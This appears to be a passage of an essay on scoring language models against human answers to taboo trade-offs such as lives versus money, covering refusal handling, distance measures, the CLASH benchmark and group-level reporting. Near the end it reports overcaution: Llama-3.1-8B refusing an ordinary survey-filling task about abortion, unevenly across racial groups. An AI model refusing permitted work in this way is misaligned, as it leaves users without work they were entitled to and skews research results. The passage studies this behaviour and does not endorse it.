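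The post doesn't specify whether the 60% is a share of everyone or only of the opponents. If it is a share of everyone, opposition fell from 90 people in 100 to 60, so a third of the opponents relented. If it is a share of the opponents, 40% of them relented and 54 people in 100 were still against. The second reading matches the account by Iliev and colleagues.

In an interview with Thought Economics, the economist Alvin Roth describes principled opposition as not depending on outcomes. To people who hold it, a policy that fails to prevent the wrong is a bad policy, but its failure is no reason to reconsider the principle. An evaluator could look for such people with Tetlock's method, which is to ask opponents for their reasons, change the proposal to address each one, and ask again. Opponents who relent were probably worried about consequences, while the rest may have a principled objection.

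They are only candidates, because someone may not believe in the safeguards or may have a worry she didn't mention, such as the seller's health. The evaluator should therefore ask what, if anything, would change her mind. Some people may also relent because they are tired of being the difficult one. To measure this, the evaluator could give a second group of opponents a change that shouldn't matter, such as a different name for the hospital. If 40% relented when their worries were met and 10% relented over the new name, about 30 percentage points would be due to the worries. (The 10% is hypothetical.)

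The same sequence of questions would be useful with a language model. Suppose one model opposes organ sales until the question includes the vouchers and the guaranteed income, and another opposes them throughout. Both match the human majority on the first question, but they resemble different groups of opponents. Adding the safeguards one at a time would also show which ones changed the model's answers and which changed people's.

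The Bet On It post favours both markets and concludes that there is "no pleasing most people". But its writer also says that murdering innocent people for their organs is wrong, even to save many lives, and that no talk of complex trade-offs will change his mind. He has presumably thought about the question more than most survey respondents. So a person can still refuse to weigh a trade-off after reflecting on it, and an evaluator who uses considered answers still has to decide how to represent that refusal.

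### What people do when they have to decide

An evaluator could look at choices instead, since scarce budgets set implicit prices whatever people say. Tetlock's examples include medical care, legal representation and endangered species, in passages from his 2003 article reproduced in Then Do Better's *Taboo Cognition, Tetlock*. Suppose a health service pays €20 million for a screening programme that will save ten lives, and turns down another that would save ten lives for €40 million. If it was weighing lives against money, it values a life at between €2 million and €4 million, though its managers may hate that figure.

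Unlike answers to a questionnaire, these choices have real consequences, but people may regret them. Baron and Leshner argue that a person who learns she has violated one of her values may regret the action and still hold the value, and that her guilt is a sign that the value is real. A model trained to match her behaviour would then copy the actions she feels guilty about.

But regret doesn't always mean someone would choose differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) discusses the possibility that one option is better but the gain doesn't cancel the loss. Robert, the hospital administrator who has one liver for two dying boys, could grieve for the boy he turned away and make the same decision the next day. So evaluators should ask people whether they would make the same choice again. If they would, their choice is a reasonable standard, even if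 they feel terrible about it. Otherwise, it is evidence about their behaviour but a poor guide to their values.

Another difficulty, which Raz raises, is that many people move away from a friend for a better-paid job but would be insulted by an offer of cash to stop seeing that friend. Raz thinks the difference is justified because people have to balance friendship and work as parts of a life, while taking the cash would be disloyal. Chang illustrates the distinction with human lives, noting that many people would refuse any sum to let someone die but would spend only a limited amount to rescue a sailor from a sunken submarine.

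If Raz is right, a person who took the job hasn't revealed the price at which she would sell the friendship. People evidently treat direct and indirect choices differently, though an economist might call this self-deception, since she ends up with more money and without the friend in both cases. Implicit prices are therefore a better standard for a model that helps draw up hospital budgets than for one that has to tell a family why their child's treatment costs too much.

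### A rule instead of a human answer

An evaluator could also judge a model against an institution's rule instead of looking for the right human answer. Suppose a hospital board decides that doctors must rank transplant patients by medical need and may not consider the cost of the operation. Anyone can then check whether a model follows the rule. The board can forbid a trade-off, so it doesn't have to turn anyone's refusal to make one into a number. It can also reach a decision when members of the public hold conflicting absolute values.

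This leaves the question of what makes the board legitimate. Fiske and Tetlock say a group can decide by consensus, by following its leaders, by voting or by comparing costs and benefits. Each method corresponds to one of their four models of social life, and they think there is no higher rule for choosing among the models. They also expect the method to influence the result, so a board that uses cost-benefit analysis will tend to produce a rule that resembles a price list.

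Fiske and Tetlock are dissatisfied with both usual answers, elections and technical cost-benefit analysis, because neither accounts for the variety of people's moral intuitions. They would encourage the parties to consider where each of the four models should apply. This might improve the debate, but the board would still have to write the rule.

It may also prefer to write a vague one. Fiske and Tetlock observe that officials who face taboo trade-offs tend to delay, pass the decision to someone else or obscure what they are trading, and that open reasoning is probably the least effective way to avoid blame. In another study described in Bet On It, Tetlock divided students into pro-choice, pro-life and ambivalent groups and showed them politicians who defended a position on abortion in different ways. The more complex the trade-off a politician acknowledged, the less trust and respect they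 got from their own side, and the other side gave them little credit for it. Only deeply ambivalent students preferred such politicians.

A board that expects this reaction could adopt a vague rule such as "give due weight to both life and cost", which almost no model could break. The evaluator can avoid this by using a rule as a standard only if it gives a definite answer in the cases to be tested. A definite rule may still be bad, but people can read it and campaign against it. It would be much harder to challenge a standard that exists only as an average over thousands of forced choices.

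A legitimate board would probably want to know what the public thinks before adopting a rule, so refusals and considered answers would still matter as evidence. But a model's compliance with the rule wouldn't show that it agrees with people.

### What to state in advance

The choice of standard can greatly change the result. Suppose 100 people respond to Tetlock's questions as the second reading of his figures implies, and the 10 original supporters don't change their minds. A model that supports an organ market with all the safeguards agrees with 10 of the 100 first answers and 46 of the 100 considered ones. It also breaks any rule that forbids selling organs. An evaluator who picks the standard after seeing the model's answer can therefore report either that the model is far from human opinion or that nearly half of people agree with it.

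Considered answers seem the best default for judging a general claim that a model reflects human values, provided that the researchers challenged both sides. Researchers should also report people's first refusals, because these show which questions people will object to when a model raises them. For a system that allocates organs or money, a published rule is a better standard, because the people affected need to know the rule. Implicit prices are useful for predicting decisions, but researchers also need to ask people whether they would choose the same way again.

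Whichever standard evaluators choose, they should write down several things before they test the model:

- They should say whether the model is choosing, advising someone or judging another person's choice, and why the standard suits that role.
- If they use first answers, they should explain how they will separate principled refusals from confusion.
- If they use considered answers, they should publish the exact challenges, including those for people who accepted the trade, and say which answer counts if someone changes her mind twice.
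- If they use real choices, they should say whose choices these were, what alternatives those people had and whether they stand by them.
- If they use a rule, they should give its text, name the body that adopted it and list the test cases that it doesn't settle.
- They should say what they will do with people who still refuse at the end, since neither reflection nor necessity will bring everyone to an answer.

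## How can an AI's answer be scored when people refuse to answer?

The human standard an evaluator chooses may include many refusals, and how the evaluator scores them can reverse the ranking of the models. In the invented hospital sample from the discussion of forced choices, 40 of 100 people saved the patient's life, 15 kept the money and 45 refused. Suppose a researcher asks three hypothetical models the same question 100 times each.

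| | Life | Money | Refuse | Gap if refusals are dropped | Distance if refusals are kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40 | 15 | 45 | – | – |
| Model X | 73 | 27 | 0 | 0.3 points | 0.45 |
| Model Y | 40 | 10 | 50 | 7.3 points | 0.05 |
| Model Z | 0 | 0 | 100 | No score | 0.55 |

Model X looks almost perfect on one measure and poor on the other.

### Dropping the refusals

The simplest rule is to remove every refusal and compare the remaining choices. Of the 55 people who chose, 72.7% chose the life. Model X chose it 73% of the time, and Model Y did so in 40 of its 50 choices, or 80%. Model Z made no choices, so it gets no score.

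This rule measures whether a model chooses as people do when they are willing to choose, which is worth knowing. But X gets its near-perfect result by always answering a question that almost half of the people refused to answer.

Researchers also drop whole questions. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compared language models with respondents to a European survey. The median respondent answered all 47 questions about values, so human refusals were rare. People most often declined to place themselves on a left–right scale (14.9%) or to say how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment at work (13.2%). At least one model also refused each of these questions completely, so the main analysis left out the two questions that could have shown most about refusals.

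Models don't all refuse the same questions. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026), the share of missing answers varied with the model and the experimental condition. Mistral 8x7B, for example, left more questions unanswered in one study when the prompt introduced political parties. If models skip different questions, their scores aren't directly comparable. A researcher who drops refusals should at least publish the refusal rates for people and for each model.

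### Keeping refusal as an answer

The alternative is to treat "refuse" as a third answer and compare all three shares. A common measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV = ½ × Σ |model's share − people's share|

For Model X, this gives ½ × (0.33 + 0.12 + 0.45) = 0.45. The distance is the share of a model's answers that would have to change to match the people's. Model X would have to replace 45 of its 100 choices with refusals, while Model Y would have to change only five answers.

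A distance is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Another random sample of 100 people from the same population would differ from the first by about 0.08 on average, so Y is as close as another group of people would be. *CogGym* (2026), which compares models with people on many cognitive tasks, publishes a human reference and a random baseline for such comparisons. On its text tasks, the normalised divergence (lower is better) was 0.05 for the human reference, 0.10 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.28 for random answers.

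On the hospital question, a model that picked one of the three answers at random would be only 0.18 from people's answers, far closer than X or Z. When people are this divided, a model can do well by guessing. Evaluators therefore need to include questions on which people mostly agree, where random answers would do badly.

A small distance can also hide a missing answer. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of attempts to make models reflect the variety of human preferences, gives an example in which people split 70/20/10 and a model predicts 70/30/0. The distance is only 0.1, but the model has left out an answer that one person in ten gave. If that answer was a refusal, an evaluator who reported only the distance would miss that the model never refuses.

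Other measures of distance have their own problems. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to predict how people disagree about matters such as irony and sarcasm. Earlier rounds used cross-entropy, but the organisers replaced it because research had found that it behaves counterintuitively. For unordered answers they now use the Manhattan distance, which in its basic form is twice the total variation distance. For ordered scales they use the Wasserstein distance, which also takes into account how far apart the answers are on the scale. On their six-point sarcasm scale, predicting a 2 when someone answered 1 is a smaller error than predicting a 6.

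The Wasserstein distance would be a poor choice for the hospital question, because the researcher would have to decide where to put refusal on a scale from life to money. Putting it in the middle would treat people who reject the trade as if they wanted a compromise. Another common measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, becomes infinite if a model never gives an answer that some people gave, so X and Z would tie for last place even though one never refuses and the other always does.

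Researchers have already scored moral judgements in this way, but mostly without refusals. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 personal dilemmas and 51,776 verdicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They asked each model for as many verdicts on a dilemma as people had given, then compared the share of model verdicts that found the behaviour acceptable with the share of human verdicts that did. With only two possible verdicts, the absolute difference between those shares is the total variation distance.

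The best individual models, including GPT-4o-mini and o1 (since replaced by newer models), differed from people by 0.25 on average. Models matched people well when nearly everyone agreed. When people were almost evenly split, the difference for the GPT models rose to about 0.34, often because a model kept giving the same verdict, usually "acceptable".

Forum members could also say that everyone was at fault, that nobody was, or that they needed more information. These verdicts made up only 1.4% of the total, but because Russo and colleagues removed them, their results can't show how well a model matches people who reject both main options.

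Their method of preparing the dilemmas would be useful for retesting older studies. Because models have probably trained on the forum's posts, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each one and then asked it three times whether the new version came from the forum. They kept only the 7.2% of posts that it never recognised. Someone who wanted to give a model Robert's dilemma could rewrite and check it in the same way.

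### Should one adviser answer like a crowd?

Model Y has the smallest distance, but few hospitals would want to use it. It might recommend paying for a transplant one day and refuse to discuss an identical case the next, so two patients with the same needs could get different treatment by chance. We don't expect a human adviser to change her mind at random so that her answers match an opinion poll, and it isn't obvious why we should expect it of a model. Model Z at least gives the most common human answer every time.

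This objection seems right about how an adviser should behave, but the researcher can still use the distribution of human answers to test how well the adviser predicts them. The researcher can ask Z how 100 people would respond and score its forecast with the same formula. If Z predicted 42 answers for the life, 13 for the money and 45 refusals, its distance would be only 0.02, even though it always refuses to make the choice itself. The researcher would then judge its advice separately.

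Sampling a model's own choices may understate what it knows about people's opinions. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) cites evidence that models are generally more accurate when they report a population's opinions directly than when they reproduce them through repeated answers. Wu and Bodhwani separate learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on it. Even *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), which tries to make a model's answers match the distribution of human answers, acknowledges that other aims may be equally valuable in other settings.

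One such aim is to tell the user about the range of views people hold, which researchers call Overton pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani propose two measures for it:

Coverage = positions that both people and the model give / positions that people give

Validity = positions that both people and the model give / positions that the model gives

People took three positions on the hospital question, counting the view that nobody should make this trade. An adviser that explained only the case for the life and the case for the money would have a coverage of two thirds and a validity of 1. If it added the third position and one that nobody held, its coverage would rise to 1 and validity fall to 0.75. Neither measure accounts for how common a view is, so an adviser could score 1 on both while giving a view held by one person the same space as one held by half the population.

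Matching the distribution of answers is still the right aim when a model stands in for survey respondents, because a simulated sample with no refusals would mislead anyone who used it to plan a real survey. The evaluator therefore has to know whether the model will simulate survey respondents or advise one person before choosing this score.

### A benchmark where "ambiguous" can be correct

Another way to avoid forcing a choice is to count indecision as correct in some cases. *CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) does this for 345 high-stakes dilemmas in medicine, business, journalism and government. The researchers collected human-written dilemmas from public websites and used GPT-4o to suggest a disputed action for each, with a value on either side. One researcher checked the actions, and eight students revised the values.

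In one dilemma, a psychiatrist who counsels transgender teenagers considers training to give hormone therapy himself. His patients have trouble finding doctors who offer it. But if he controlled their treatment, they might stop telling him about their doubts. The values in conflict are fairer access to health care and the integrity of the therapeutic relationship.

GPT-4o then wrote 11 descriptions for each dilemma of a "Character A" who holds these values in different proportions, and five people edited them. The model being tested has to say whether Character A would find the action acceptable, and can answer "Yes", "No" or "Ambiguous". Five of the 11 descriptions cover characters whose values don't change:

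- In two "Straightforward" descriptions, one value clearly dominates. The correct answer is yes in one and no in the other, and the character feels no discomfort.
- In two "Swayed Contrast" descriptions, the character cares about both values but puts one first. The correct answer is again yes or no, but with discomfort.
- In the "Simple Contrast" description, the character holds both values equally, and the correct answer is "Ambiguous".

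Three students who didn't know the intended answers labelled the descriptions and agreed with one another almost perfectly (average Cohen's kappa of 0.985, where 1 is perfect). Two other people answered questions about 50 of the situations and got 92.8% right.

The table shows the accuracy of four of the 14 models on the two kinds of conflict. Guessing would get about 33%.

| Model | Both values equal ("Ambiguous" is correct) | One value comes first ("Yes" or "No" is correct) |
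|---|---|---|
| Mistral-123B | 62.90% | 85.22% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 51.01% | 95.22% |
| GPT-5 | 24.06% | 95.36% |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 12.46% | 96.96% |

GPT-5 correctly identified only 83 of the 345 evenly torn characters, and Mistral-123B did best of the 14 models. Newer models have since replaced these. GPT-5's overall accuracy was still 86.14%, so an average can easily hide this weakness. The two scores need to be reported together, because a model that always answered "Ambiguous" would get 100% on one and 0% on the other.

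Some models gave a firm answer even though their reasoning was uncertain. In one dilemma, debiting a customer's account without consent would save a woman called Carole from losing her job. Qwen3-32B reasoned that the answer might be no, then that Character A might see the action as a necessary evil, and finally answered "No".

Models did much better at predicting discomfort. When a character put one value first but still cared about the other, GPT-5 correctly predicted the character's unease 98.61% of the time. So GPT-5's trouble with evenly torn characters probably isn't a general failure to notice that people find such decisions hard.

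The other six descriptions involve characters who change their minds or consider doing so. In the "Half-Shift" cases, a character first favours one value, then comes to hold both equally. On average, accuracy was 42.95 percentage points lower for the character's current view than for the earlier one. The correct answer about the current view in these cases is "Ambiguous", so much of the drop may come from the same tendency to avoid that answer, though Lee and colleagues interpret it as difficulty in following changes of values. In the "False-Shift" cases, where the character considers changing but doesn't, the drop was only 4.06 points for GPT-5 and 5.21 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

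*CLASH* suits tragic trade-offs better than taboo ones. Its ambivalent characters are torn between two values, whereas someone who thinks a hospital should never weigh a life against money may not be torn. Her answer in *CLASH* would be a plain "No", even if she objected to the question. *CLASH* also takes its correct answers from descriptions of how much the character cares about each value, so a high score would show that a model can interpret a described person, not that it matches a real population. A version for protected values would need real respondents and an extra answer option, such as "Nobody should make this trade".

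### Predicting outrage and blame

An evaluator can also score a model on how well it predicts people's reactions to someone else's decision. The evaluator writes new stories with the same structure as Robert's, has people rate the decision-maker, and asks the model to predict their average ratings. This tests whether the model's predictions account for people's objections to the weighing as well as to the outcome.

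A correlation, the usual summary, can miss whether a model has taken hesitation into account. Suppose a model is given the four taboo versions of Robert's story and predicts an outrage score of 5.5 whenever he chooses the hospital's other needs and 2 whenever he saves Johnny. Its predictions correlate at 0.90 with the real averages, although they don't depend on his hesitation.

Scoring the differences between matched versions of a story would be better. The average error is also worth reporting, since predictions that were all two points too high could still correlate perfectly with human ratings. As with choices, the evaluator should report the spread of those ratings, because some groups, such as the libertarian students, may feel hardly any outrage.

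Outrage and refusal to trade are also worth scoring separately. In *Does moral commitment predict resistance to corruption?* (Tanner, Linder and Sohn, 2022), students at a French business school completed a questionnaire that measured whether they considered integrity tradable and, separately, how they reacted when someone compromised it. Three weeks later, they played a bribery game for real money, in which a successful bribe benefited two players at a third's expense. Those who treated compromises to integrity as unacceptable were less willing to accept bribes. This is some evidence that such answers predict behaviour, at least for small bribes among students.

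A model's ability to predict outrage doesn't show how it will behave. Models in the study of cultural taboos often identified a taboo when asked directly and then broke it in conversation. A model could likewise predict that people would be furious with Robert for a decision and still recommend that decision. The score is most useful for a model that drafts public announcements or explains decisions to families, because that work depends heavily on knowing what will offend people.

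### Asking twice

Refusals and forced choices measure different things, so a researcher can score them separately. The researcher first allows the model to refuse and records whether it identifies the trade as taboo. The researcher then explains that nobody can avoid or postpone the decision and asks which option the model would choose.

In the invented sample, 80 of the 100 people chose the life once nobody could refuse. Suppose Y splits its 50 refusals evenly when it has to choose, which gives it 65 choices for the life out of 100, and Z chooses the life 80 times, the same as the people. Z is then closer to people in what it chooses when it can't refuse, even though Y was much closer in how often it refused, and a single score would have hidden one of these facts.

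The first step needs to distinguish kinds of refusal as well as count them. The grading instructions for *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models decline to answer unanswerable questions, group "I don't know" with responses that point out a problem with the question. That is sensible for unanswerable questions, but here it would put a model that can't decide in the same category as one that objects to the trade.

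The opposite error is to count a response as an ordinary choice because it contains an answer. When Jalal-Kamali told models to keep values out of their reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7 openly challenged the instruction but still completed the task in 17 of 100 cases, compared with 5 for GPT-5. GPT-5 more often rejected the instruction and withheld the content (16 cases, compared with 8 for Claude). If a model answers the hospital question with "Pay for the transplant, but nobody should have to weigh a child against equipment", it has recognised the taboo and made a choice. The researcher should record both, for people as well as models.

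The closest existing procedure appears to be in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025). When a model answers "Unknown" to a multiple-choice question, one follow-up removes that option and tells the model to choose from the rest. Another asks whether the model abstained because the question was too hard or because nobody could answer it from the information given.

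Both prompts would need changes for a taboo trade-off. The prompt that removes the option to abstain also tells the model to pay more attention and avoid mistakes, which suggests that abstaining was wrong. A researcher could instead tell the model that its first answer was acceptable and that the next question is about an emergency. The other prompt's list of reasons would need a moral one, such as "People should not make this trade".

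Two-step scoring can still fail if the second step is unrealistic. A model that proposes a lottery or asks for more funding may be describing what a good hospital would do. If the model refuses again after the researcher rules out those alternatives, the researcher should report the second refusal instead of repeating the question until the model chooses an option. Researchers should ask people the same number of times as the model, because repetition alone changes some answers.

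### Changing the format

Because people's answers depend on the format of the question, an evaluator can use several formats and report how much the results vary. The hospital question could be asked as a free-text question, a choice between two options, a choice with a way to refuse, and a request to rate each option separately. Both people and models would have to answer all four versions.

The spread shows whether a match depends on one format, but its two ends alone can't show whether a model's answers change with the format as people's do. In the invented sample, 40% of people choose the life when they can refuse, and 80% do when they can't. Suppose Model X chooses the life 73% of the time in both formats. Its result lies within the human range, but it isn't affected by the option to refuse, which changes people's answers most. Publishing the results for each format side by side would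 make this clear.

Seemingly minor changes in wording can affect a model's score. Accuracy on *CLASH* fell significantly when the questions addressed the model in the first person instead of asking about a third party. Wu and Bodhwani also warn that three ways of collecting a model's answers measure different things: the probabilities it assigns to the first word of its answer, the shares in repeated answers, and the percentages written in its answers. A researcher who used one for Model X and another for Model Y might mistake a difference between the methods for a difference between the models.

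A wide spread of answers doesn't necessarily count against a model, since people's answers vary too. Whether the model should copy that variation depends on the standard chosen. The main weakness of this approach is that the number of formats has no natural limit, and a researcher could keep only those that give favorable results. Listing the formats before the test would prevent this.

### Reporting groups separately

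An average can match even when no group does, as with the three groups in the health insurance survey. Refusals make this especially likely, because they may come mostly from people with a protected value. Suppose 50 of the 100 people say that life is a protected value and 50 don't, and a researcher asks a model to predict each group's answers.

| Group | People: life / money / refuse | Model's prediction: life / money / refuse |
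|---|---|---|
| Protected value (50) | 10 / 0 / 40 | 30 / 15 / 5 |
| No protected value (50) | 30 / 15 / 5 | 10 / 0 / 40 |
| Total (100) | 40 / 15 / 45 | 40 / 15 / 45 |

The model has the two groups reversed, so its distance from each group is 0.70 even though its distance from the total is zero. Wu and Bodhwani use a similar two-group example to argue that matching a whole population is no evidence of matching the groups within it.

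Smaller groups also give less certain results. Differences that arise by chance are about 40% larger in a group of 50 people than in a sample of 100, and almost three times as large in a group of 12, the number of libertarian students. Evaluators should therefore publish the size of each group and an estimate of the uncertainty, and avoid dividing the sample so finely that the ranking depends on chance.

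A stricter test is to have the model predict each person's response. In the competition that Leonardelli and colleagues describe, some teams had to predict the label each person would give, and the organisers counted the errors. For protected values, a researcher could give a model a woman's answers about rivers and forests, then ask it to predict whether she would refuse to weigh a life against money. A model that always predicted refusal, the most common response, would be right for 45 of the 100 people, so a useful model would have to do clearly better.

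### Protected value or general caution?

All the rules that keep refusals assume that a model's refusal means something like a person's. But a model may refuse the hospital question because it avoids medical decisions, or because the question mentions a child's death. In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), models answered a survey about abortion as 627 invented women. Llama-3.1-8B refused for 52 to 64 of them in each of three runs, and no other model refused. In one reply, Llama said it couldn't create content that "promotes or condones abortion", although its task was to fill in a questionnaire.

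The model also refused more often for some racial groups than others, at least once for 8.1% of the white women and 75.0% of the women whose race was listed as "Other". A researcher who counted the refusals as answers would have concluded that women in some groups object to the survey, and one who dropped the refusals would have lost many of those women from the results.

Questions can distinguish between these explanations if they have the same length, tone and level of detail, and differ only in what the model has to decide. The table shows how a model would respond if each explanation were the only true one.

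| Question | Won't trade lives for money | Avoids hospital decisions | Avoids mentions of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child's transplant or new hospital equipment | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Two kinds of hospital equipment at the same price | Chooses | Refuses | Chooses |
| Two surgeons at the same price, one of whom loses fewer patients | Chooses | Refuses | Refuses |
| A road barrier that prevents deaths or a lower toll | Refuses | Chooses | Refuses |

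The question about surgeons is particularly useful because it mentions death and involves a serious decision without asking anyone to give up a life for money. Someone with a protected value for life should find it easy to answer.

A simple score is the refusal rate for taboo trade-offs minus the rate for matched routine ones. If people refuse 45% of the taboo questions and 3% of the routine ones, the difference is 42 points. If Model Y refuses 50% and 5%, its difference is 45 points, and most of its refusals seem to depend on what is being traded. (The routine rates are hypothetical.) If Model Z refuses everything, its difference is zero whether or not it would accept taboo trade-offs if it were less cautious. To find out, the researcher would need a version of the questions, or a setting for the model, in which it answers the routine ones.

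No published study seems to have applied the full set of controls to choices between lives and money. A model that passed them might still have learned to refuse from examples of this kind of trade, and its answers alone couldn't show whether it has anything like a human commitment. That may not matter much if the aim is only to compare behaviour. People who hold a protected value usually refuse the trade themselves and also blame others who make it, so an evaluator could ask the model to judge Robert as well. If it refuses to choose between Johnny and the equipment but judges it acceptable for Robert to pick the equipment, its refusal is probably a rule about what it may say.
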